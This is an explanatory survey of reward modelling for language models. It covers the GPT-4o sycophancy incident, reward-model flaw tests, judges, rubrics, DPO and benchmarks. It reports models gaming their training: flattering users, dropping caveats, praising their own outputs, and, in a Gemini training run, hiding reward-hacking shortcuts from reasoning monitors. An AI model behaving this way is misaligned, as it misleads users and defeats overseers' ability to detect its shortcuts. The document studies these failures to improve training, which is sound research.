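OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't disclose how it weighted the signals or turned the ratings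 into rewards.

Adding a reward signal can reverse the ranking of two answers even if the original signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. With 90% of the weight on the main signal, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.92 to 0.45. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60.

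In OpenAI's tests before release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers.

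By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials went well. It also planned an optional testing phase in which users could give feedback before some releases.

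An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when reading an answer, possibly before acting on it.

Short-term ratings could encourage other habits. If users tend to like replies that end by offering more help, perhaps because better replies often do, the offer would earn reward by itself. The policy would then learn to add one even when the user needed nothing more. A reward for keeping conversations going would have the same effect more directly.

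### Testing reward models on polished flaws

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open scalar reward models could tell sound answers from flawed ones that look just as good. For the legal and policy questions, two lawyers wrote or revised sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students checked the results. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer, so length could not explain much of the reward models' behaviour. General questions from an existing benchmark brought the total to 967 test pairs, covering 13 kinds of flaw.

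One flaw was removing appropriate caveats, which makes an answer sound too certain. The table shows how often each reward model scored the unflawed answer higher.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Caveats removed | Worst kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 71.4% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% | 74.3% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
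| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 62.9% | 60.9% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% | 77.1% | 61.4% |

A reward model can do well on average and still have a serious weakness. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the sound answer higher in about three-quarters of all pairs, but in nearly four-fifths of the pairs about caveats, it scored the overconfident answer at least as high. A policy trained against it would have a strong incentive to drop its caveats, much like one trained on Anthropic's election example.

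Size helped overall within the InternLM2 family, where the 20B model beat the 1.8B model by 10 points. But on one type of answer that relied on false or unsupported authority, the 20B model scored only 79.1%, while the 1.8B model scored 95.5%. Across families, a 3B Skywork model outscored the 20B InternLM2 model, and the two 8B models were 12 points apart. Differences in training data and method could account for these gaps.

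#### Editing the scalar head

The usual remedy is to train the reward model further on pairs that expose its weaknesses. The researchers instead edited the weights of the scalar head. They identified the three or four kinds of flaw that each model handled worst in the professional questions. For each kind, they took the training pairs on which the model had failed, subtracted the sound answer's hidden state from the flawed one's, and averaged the differences to get a direction that represents the flaw. They then reduced the part of the head's weights that pointed in those directions.

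Removing that part completely, which corresponds to a strength of 1, would make the two answers score the same on average across the failed pairs. The edit has to be stronger than that to make the sound answer score higher, so the researchers used strengths from 1.1 to 2.5.

The edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two versions given further training. GRM-Llama-3.2 improved from 46.5% to 82.9% on its targeted flaws, but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on hard mathematics pairs from RM-Bench. The 20B InternLM2 model also fell from 88.1% to 83.4% at recognising polished answers with factual or logical flaws. A direction that represents a flaw can evidently also carry useful information. These results come from fixed pairs, and reinforcement learning could still exploit flaws that the edit did not target.

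### Combining several reward models

The eight reward models often failed on different flaws, so combining their scores may reduce errors. To build an ensemble, developers train several reward models and use, for example, their average or lowest score. Suppose one of three reward models overrates a flattering answer by 1.5 points and the other two score it correctly. Averaging cuts the error to 0.5 points, and taking the lowest score removes it.

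An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. If the raters liked long answers, every reward model trained on their choices may overrate length, in which case the average will too. Reward models built on the same base model can also share the values it learned in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Li and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

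Duan and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models on RewardBench:

| Base model | Training comparisons | Single reward model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The gains from the ensembles were small, and in one case the ensemble did worse. The benefit may be larger than accuracy on fixed pairs suggests, since the main purpose of an ensemble is to stop a policy from exploiting one network's peculiarities during training. But every member takes up memory and must score every response, so an ensemble of five 8B reward models needs about as much memory and compute as a single 40B model.

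### Fresh comparisons and early stopping

Fresh comparisons, like those from Anthropic's weekly rounds, can correct a reward model's errors on the new kinds of answer a policy has learned to write, but they won't remove a bias that the raters have. If raters like being agreed with, each new round will teach the reward model to favour agreement again. Ratings from ChatGPT's own users were highly relevant feedback, yet OpenAI believes they probably made the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update worse.

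Early stopping means ending reinforcement learning before the policy exploits the reward model too much. Anthropic's check with a second reward model can help determine when to stop, but it misses errors that both models share, such as overrating flattery.

The formula for how features spread also shows when stopping early can help. If only a few highly polished guesses score well, as in the earlier example, light training reduces guessing and only heavy training increases it, so stopping early enough avoids the problem. If guesses score higher on average, even light training makes them more common. Stopping early then limits the damage but gives up some of the improvements from further training.

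### When a penalty teaches concealment

A penalty can also fail by changing what a policy reveals instead of what it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as code written to pass the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

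According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

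If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, although the behaviour had become worse and harder to detect.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised makes shortcuts easier to find, though it doesn't stop a model from taking them.

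## Reward models that write judgments, and policies that judge themselves

A generative reward model, or judge, writes an evaluation along with its verdict, whereas a scalar reward model returns only a number. Developers can read that evaluation and train the judge to give better reasons. Some developers have removed the separate scoring network, and in some systems the policy now judges its own responses.

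### How a judge works

A generative reward model keeps the language model's next-token layer, which a scalar reward model replaces. In the simplest design, the judge's prompt contains a user's request and two responses labelled A and B, and the judge predicts which letter comes next. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the training loss as −ln P, where P is the probability the judge assigns to the letter that people chose. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same form, but its P is calculated from the difference between the two responses' scores. Many newer judges write their reasoning before giving the letter.

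*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that Nvidia built from a Qwen3 model several times the size of the policy. Given a conversation, the user's latest request and two responses, the judge writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each response. It then gives each one a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The helpfulness scores add information because two poor responses can get the same ranking as two excellent ones.

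Nvidia trained the judge with GRPO on HelpSteer3, a public set of human votes on chatbot answers, and synthetic safety examples. The judge wrote eight evaluations of each pair, and each evaluation earned

reward = −10 × F − |h₁ − H₁| − |h₂ − H₂| − |r − R|

where h₁, h₂ and r are the judge's two scores and ranking, and H₁, H₂ and R are the correct values from the dataset. F is 1 if the evaluation breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dataset gives scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2. An evaluation with 5, 2 and 1 earns −2, and one with 3, 3 and 4 earns −4, so training makes the first more probable relative to the second. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the judge could not gain by favouring one position.

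The formula does not score the reasoning. Training still changes it, because reasoning that tends to lead to accurate numbers becomes more probable, but a bad argument that leads to the right numbers gets the same reward as a good one. Nvidia cites studies in which generative reward models performed better on unfamiliar responses than Bradley–Terry models did. However, Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges often produced worse policies.

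### Scoring a group through pairs

GRPO needs a reward for each response, but this judge compares responses in pairs. Nemotron 3 Nano generated 16 responses to each prompt, so comparing every pair would take 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons. Nvidia instead compared each response only with the next, and the last with the first, which took 16 comparisons. Each response appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second, which helps to offset any bias towards one position.

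The basic reward is the average of a response's helpfulness scores from its two comparisons. If the judge gives both responses in a pair the same score, the program breaks the tie by adding 3.5 minus the ranking to the first score and subtracting the same amount from the second. With a ranking of 2, two scores of 4 become 5.5 and 2.5. That gap is three times the gap between scores of 4 and 3, so the tie-break can exaggerate a preference.

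Most pairs of responses are never compared directly, so their rewards are comparable only if the judge scores consistently. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, went back to comparing all 120 pairs per prompt to get a better training signal. With 128 prompts per step, this meant judging 15,360 pairs instead of 2,048, which was practical partly because the stage lasted only about 30 steps.

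Nemotron 3 Nano's responses grew longer during this training, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The judge received only the answer, so the extra reasoning could not have raised its scores directly. Nvidia added a small bonus for responses shorter than others in their group, and a further bonus for the shortest response if its quality was in the top fifth. Responses became 30% shorter without a loss of accuracy.

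#### Counting wins

Other judges give only a preference, which the training program must convert into a number. A common method compares each response with a reference response and uses as the reward the probability the judge assigns to the letter that names the response as the winner. That probability is often close to 0 or 1 after the judge has written its reasoning, so a slightly better response and a far better one get almost the same reward.

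In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues count wins instead. They trained a scalar reward model and a judge from the same 8B Llama model on HelpSteer3, and used both to train an 8B policy. The judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

| Reward for the policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 27.4 | 6.4 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 |
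| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Wins against the policy's other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins against fixed reference responses | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 |

Counting wins helped more than replacing the scalar reward model with a judge, but it also takes more computation. Comparing 16 responses with eight references takes 128 judgments, more than the 120 needed to compare every pair of responses, and collecting eight votes per comparison would take 1,024. Fixed references require fewer judgments than comparing all pairs only when there are few references or many responses.

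Verdicts can also contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The researchers handle such cycles by asking the judge several times and giving priority to the verdicts with the clearest majorities.

### Rewarding good reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges choose the right response for the reasons people give. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the human expert. Like the expert, o3 pointed out that the other response left out the product's name and exceeded 100 characters. The reasons o3-mini gave were the chosen response's emoji and a heading that included "Under 100 Characters", but it did not check the length.

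Across the test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons than the other. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of those reasons.

The researchers then trained a judge with a reward that multiplies two parts. The first is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The second rises with how many of a human annotator's reasons the judge finds and how early it lists them. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons that match is 1 after its first reason and 2/3 after its third, so the second part is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the judge's second and third reasons matched instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29.

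This judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, on average 5% higher than judges trained on verdicts alone. A policy trained with it also did 7% better at creative writing. Training on verdicts alone had made the judge's reasons less like people's, and the new reward reversed that decline. The method still depends on people to write the reasons.

Step 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model from the Chinese company StepFun, uses another model for this check. Its judge compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the response is better. During the judge's training, a verifier called MetaRM checks its reasoning and lowers its reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic. When StepFun trained policies for 200 steps with and without this check, the check improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. MetaRM doesn't need a human explanation for each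 pair, but it can make mistakes.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgment into a list of criteria, each with a weight. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the usual reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Criteria for unwanted behaviour have negative weights, and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1. People or models can write the rubric in advance. Chen and colleagues instead train a judge to write its own rubric for each pair of responses, apply every criterion and then choose the better response.

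When the scores for each criterion are added up, an answer can make up for missing a crucial criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a rubric gives equal weight to recommending urgent care when needed, offering fluids, keeping the room cool and checking the temperature again later. An answer that meets every criterion except urgent care scores 0.75, while one that only recommends urgent care scores 0.25.

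*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this effect in a 4B Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. The answers had become four times as long, but cutting them by 42% did not restore their quality.

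Changing how the criteria combine did help. The researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if a response met every criterion in it, which recovered about a third of the loss with the criteria's wording unchanged. Their full method also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 35.0 on the detailed rubrics and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Rubric training did not harm creative writing, where two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained policy in nearly every comparison.

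A rubric also doesn't remove the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. One bias favours responses that contain praise of their own quality. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the same problem in models that learn to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A model can raise its score by praising its own prediction, so the developers base part of the reward on a fixed rule that praise can't influence.

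### Fitting the policy directly to comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It removes the reward model by rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty to give the score r:

r = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + β × ln Z

The first term depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference copy assign to the response. Z, the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, is hard to calculate because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. It therefore cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another:

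P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(a − b))

Here a is the logarithm of A's new probability divided by its old one, and b is the same for B. The loss is −ln P for the response that people chose, as with an ordinary reward model, but training adjusts the policy itself.

At the start, the policy and the reference copy are identical, so a and b are zero, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose people chose A, β is 0.1, and training doubles A's probability and halves B's. The difference a − b is then 1.39, P rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. P reaches 0.69 when the difference is 8, for example if A becomes about 55 times as probable and B about 55 times less probable. In a 500-token response, changing each token's probability by an average of 0.8% is enough to produce a 55-fold change.

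DPO needs only the policy and the reference copy, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. But it learns only from the comparisons it is given, which become less representative of the policy's own responses as the policy changes. The loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, relative to the reference copy. It can therefore fall while A becomes less probable, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor.

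In the *RRC* experiments, the DPO policy scored 29.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.0 on Arena-Hard v2. The policy trained against an 8B scalar reward model on the same preference data scored 33.2 and 7.4. The comparison covers one dataset and one policy, but it fits the idea that scoring fresh responses helps. Developers can combine the approaches by having a judge label new pairs for DPO, as Raychev and colleagues did, but this again requires a separate scorer.

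### Checking answers with a rule

Verifiable rewards also remove the need for a reward model, but only for tasks whose answers a program can check. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano on about 121,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 programming problems with up to 50 tests each, and 135,000 multiple-choice questions. For office tasks such as scheduling meetings, a program compared the final state of a database with the correct one. Nvidia ran this kind of training before and after RLHF.

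An exact rule can still check too little. On some tasks, Nemotron 3 Nano had to summarise a document in a specified data format. The reward depended only on the format, so a false summary in the right format received the same reward as an accurate one.

Models also check some answers in training with verifiable rewards. Nvidia used a language model to grade answers about long documents and to check whether responses followed subtle instructions spread over several turns. StepFun found that grading science and mathematics answers with a model gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker. A model can recognise that two expressions mean the same thing, so it can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form that a rule might reject.

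### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, using both rules and a reward model. Rules scored mathematics and programming answers wherever possible. The reward model compared free-form answers with known correct ones, and scored creative writing and other work with no single correct answer. DeepSeek trained the reward model from V3's fine-tuned checkpoints, using preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward.

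V3 also judged some open-ended responses itself, guided by written principles. It scored 87.0 on the original RewardBench, and 89.6 when it judged each pair six times and took a majority vote. Among the versions DeepSeek tested, the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7 and the best GPT-4o scored 86.7. A strong policy could therefore judge about as well as other leading models of the time, at least on a fixed benchmark.

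*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy acts as a generative reward model, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains the same network to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring "highly robust" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its reasoning to new tasks. Its account of the method gives no measurements for either benefit.

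Sharing one network also saves memory. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a separate judge of equal size would need memory for another 1.6 trillion. The policy still has to write its judgments one token at a time, which takes time and compute.

The final stage of V4's training merged its specialists into one model without a reward model, although rewards had already shaped the specialists. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues found that a similar method raised the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. One of the models that the new model learned to match had gone through RLHF, so the judge still influenced it indirectly.

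### Evidence for self-judging

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, used the policy as its own judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a separate judge may be unnecessary. The researchers trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy with several judges, including the policy itself and models of up to 30B parameters. The self-judged policy did nearly as well as those trained with larger judges on four benchmarks of medical, scientific and research questions. The method turns each verdict into more detailed rewards, so the result may not hold when the policy receives only a single score.

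A policy can also supply a reward without judging anything, if it answers a question several times and the program rewards the answers that agree with the majority. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that this worked as well as an answer key and avoided errors that a judge passed on to the policy. The method suits questions with short answers, because longer answers such as stories rarely match even when they are good.

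Wang and colleagues at Qwen expect human annotation to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because in their experiments models that reached the right verdict often missed the reasons that matter to people. The claim that self-judging needs little human data is still plausible, because a strong model already knows a lot about what makes a response good.

### Shared blind spots

A policy that fails to detect a mistake while writing an answer may also miss it while judging that answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 policy on its own verdicts, without showing the judge the correct answers. The verdicts became more favourable, but the answers were no more accurate.

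Judges from other families were also more likely to accept the new mistakes. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, while a Gemma judge went from accepting 76% to 92%. Requiring judges from three families to agree did not solve the problem. Before training, this panel accepted about 75% of right answers and 44% of wrong ones. Afterwards it accepted 73% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so its approval did little to distinguish between them.

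A stricter judge gave the policy less to exploit. Before training, the Qwen model accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, while a Llama model tested the same way accepted 13% of its own. Self-judging also inflated the Llama model's verdicts, but by less than it inflated the Qwen model's.

Judges can also reject good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that policies inherit a judge's errors when those errors follow a pattern. If a judge rejects correct answers at random, the policy can still learn from the rest, but if it consistently rejects one kind of correct answer, the policy learns to refuse the questions that call for it. The same happens with a jury of judges that all reject that kind of answer.

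These findings weaken the case for self-judging, but they also apply to separate judges. DeepSeek trains V4's judging with rubrics and some human annotations, which may correct some of the blind spots. It has not published a test of how many remain.

### A judge that changes during training

When the policy and the judge share parameters, every update to the policy can also change how the judge scores its outputs. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studies this problem in models that both create and evaluate images. A rising score might mean that the images have improved or that the judge has become more lenient.

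Freezing the judge removes this ambiguity by keeping its standard fixed. In one experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) used a frozen copy of a 9B Qwen3.5 model as the judge. The copy answered yes or no about each response, and only a yes earned a reward of 1. However, a frozen copy takes up memory, retains the original model's blind spots and can't improve along with the policy.

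*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that rewards based on the policy's own confidence became less stable as they were tied more closely to that confidence. It also found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. If one of four answers is right and the judge rejects all four, they get equal rewards under GRPO and the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge accepts the right answer and a wrong one, both get an advantage of 1 and the other two get −1, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct answer.

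DeepSeek's joint training could make the judge better as the policy improves, whereas a frozen judge falls behind. Whether it does depends on how well the human annotations and rubrics keep the judge's standards from drifting. One way to check would be to have the judge score the same human-rated responses throughout training.

### Which 2026 systems keep a separate scorer

DeepSeek-V4's approach has not replaced separate reward models. At least three other systems described in 2026 still use one for open-ended responses:

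| System | Scorer for open-ended responses | Separate from the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 235B generative reward model | Yes |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Generative reward model built from its own SFT model | Yes |
| Rufus-Air | 8B scalar reward model | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy, acting as a generative reward model | No |

All four systems also use verifiable rewards or other checks for some tasks. StepFun's judge has its own parameters, so updates to the policy don't change it. But the judge and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model, so they may still share many of its blind spots.

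## How reward models are tested and disclosed, and why they receive less attention

Developers often publish long reports about a new policy but say little about the reward model used to train it. Several researchers call this neglect, though they apply the word to different things. Work since 2024 has addressed part of the complaint.

### The claim of neglect

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RewardBench* that researchers documented and tested pretrained models and finished policies extensively, while reward models received "far less attention". Developers usually checked a new reward model against test sets from earlier projects, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data. Annotators had disagreed so often about the response pairs in these sets that a model's accuracy could hardly exceed 60% to 70%. Newer datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nectar, had no test sets.

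That complaint is now out of date. Later in 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues) still described RewardBench as the only earlier benchmark of its kind. In June 2025, Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 with seven other benchmarks and listed more for web agents, document retrieval and images. The 2025 survey *Sailing by the Stars* has a section on reward model benchmarks, including one for mathematics and one that covers 49 real-world scenarios.

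In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) called reward models "relatively understudied", although these networks encode human value judgments more directly than any other part of the system. A year later, the same five researchers and two others wrote that this lack of study had "recently started to change".

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calls behavioural testing of reward models a "mature cottage industry" but says that mechanistic evaluation, which traces how a network computes its score, is "almost non-existent".

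Most research on reward models is about improving them. At least a dozen papers from 2025 and 2026, including *Skywork-Reward-V2*, *Tiny Reward Models*, *PaTaRM*, *IRPM* and *RRC*, mainly present a better dataset, scorer or judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 prompts from RewardBench 2 to develop written evaluation skills for judges and kept another 1,263 for testing.

Fewer researchers take an existing reward model and try to find out what it rewards. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with users' mistakes, the HARVE team tested whether they favor polished but flawed answers, and others have looked for political bias. The HARVE team also repaired the models it tested, so inspecting reward models and improving them can overlap. Still, the claim that reward models are neglected is much more true of inspection than of benchmarks or training methods.

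### How the benchmarks work

RewardBench consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, so choosing at random would give an accuracy of about 50%. To avoid the accuracy ceiling of older test sets, Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a subtle but checkable difference. In the programming pairs, the worse response may contain a bug caused by a single wrong token. In some of the hard chat pairs, the worse response is a well-written answer to a slightly different question from the one the user asked. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusals when requests are dangerous and helpful answers when requests contain alarming words but are harmless.

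A reward model's average score can hide serious faults. Starling-RM-34B had the fifth-highest overall score among open models, at 81.4, but chose the better answer in only 31% of one set of 134 hard chat pairs. Two models with weak safety scores failed in opposite ways. UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests but the helpful answer for 95% of harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model whose own probabilities served as scores, preferred the refusal for 93% of dangerous requests but the helpful answer for only 42% of harmless ones.

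Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder. About 70% of its prompts came from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, which reward model developers were unlikely to have used. The researchers judged responses differently depending on the type of prompt. On factual questions, a response counted as accurate or inaccurate only if two language models independently agreed. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the response complied. In mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote among models' answers and then checked every example by hand.

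Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from the format, in which the right response usually has to beat three wrong ones. A reward model that wins 90% of its comparisons would beat all three only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Even Skywork's top-scoring 8B model got only 66.3 on precise instructions.

The final score gives equal weight to six subjects with very different numbers of prompts, so each of the 102 questions with several right answers counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 prompts that test whether a response stays on topic. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those trained by Malik and colleagues, who saw this as a possible sign that the other developers had tuned their models to the first version.

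Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from responses more like those a reward model scores during training. One part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The other part contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all from the same model, and automatic checks mark each response right or wrong. The researchers generally left out prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

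With 32 responses, researchers can simulate best-of-n sampling and check for overoptimisation. If a reward model is reliable, the response it picks should be correct more often as n grows. On programming problems, many reward models instead began to pick worse answers.

| Test | Contents | Source of the labels | Score from guessing | Best reward model in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
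| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Existing datasets, with human checks | 50% | 89.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Programs, language models and researchers | 25% on most prompts | 84.1 |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena users | 50% | 66.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Automatic checks | 50% when tested in pairs | 69 |

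Scores on different tests are not comparable. Individual human votes are noisy, and even a panel of leading language models predicted only 68.6% of them, so a score of 66.6 on the votes is not necessarily worse than 84.1 on RewardBench 2. RewardBench's 89.0 includes results on older test sets, which count half as much as each of its other sections.

Frick and colleagues checked PPE against real training runs. They used nine reward models to label training data for nine copies of an 8B Llama policy, trained each copy with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the outcome better than more elaborate measures, and its score in its weakest category predicted the outcome better than its average score.

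Benchmarks can also show where one kind of reward model performs worse than another. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on research reports, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Seven of the eight language models that acted as judges beat every scalar reward model. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 78.9, while the best scalar reward model averaged 63.8. However, language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had supplied the original rankings, and human reviewers removed only examples where they completely disagreed with the ranking. The benchmark may therefore favour models that judge reports as Gemini does.

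### Scoring every one-word answer

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model agrees with a label. Christian and colleagues instead looked for the responses that ten open reward models scored highest and lowest. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. This exhaustive search is certain to find the one-token answer that each model scores highest.

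Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to versions of "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest token was "homosexuals".

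The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear unusually often in rejected responses, because many of those responses are hateful. A reward model could then learn to penalise the words themselves, even in a friendly sentence. This is hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the users was 0.29, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 203rd with the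 users and 6,591st with the reward models.

Some of these gaps are not errors in the reward models, because EloEverything's visitors do not represent the public, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. The gap for "Black people" is still worrying because it fits the low scores for other minority groups in the one-word test.

The results also depended on the wording of the question. When asked for the best thing, most of the reward models gave scores that differed more among good words than among bad ones. When they were asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only half of the models showed the reversal. People show a similar effect when they choose between options with strong advantages and strong drawbacks. Annotators normally pick the better response, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences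 between harmful responses.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. All ten models showed this when the question asked for the best thing, but positive words are also more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the evidence for a general preference for common words is mixed.

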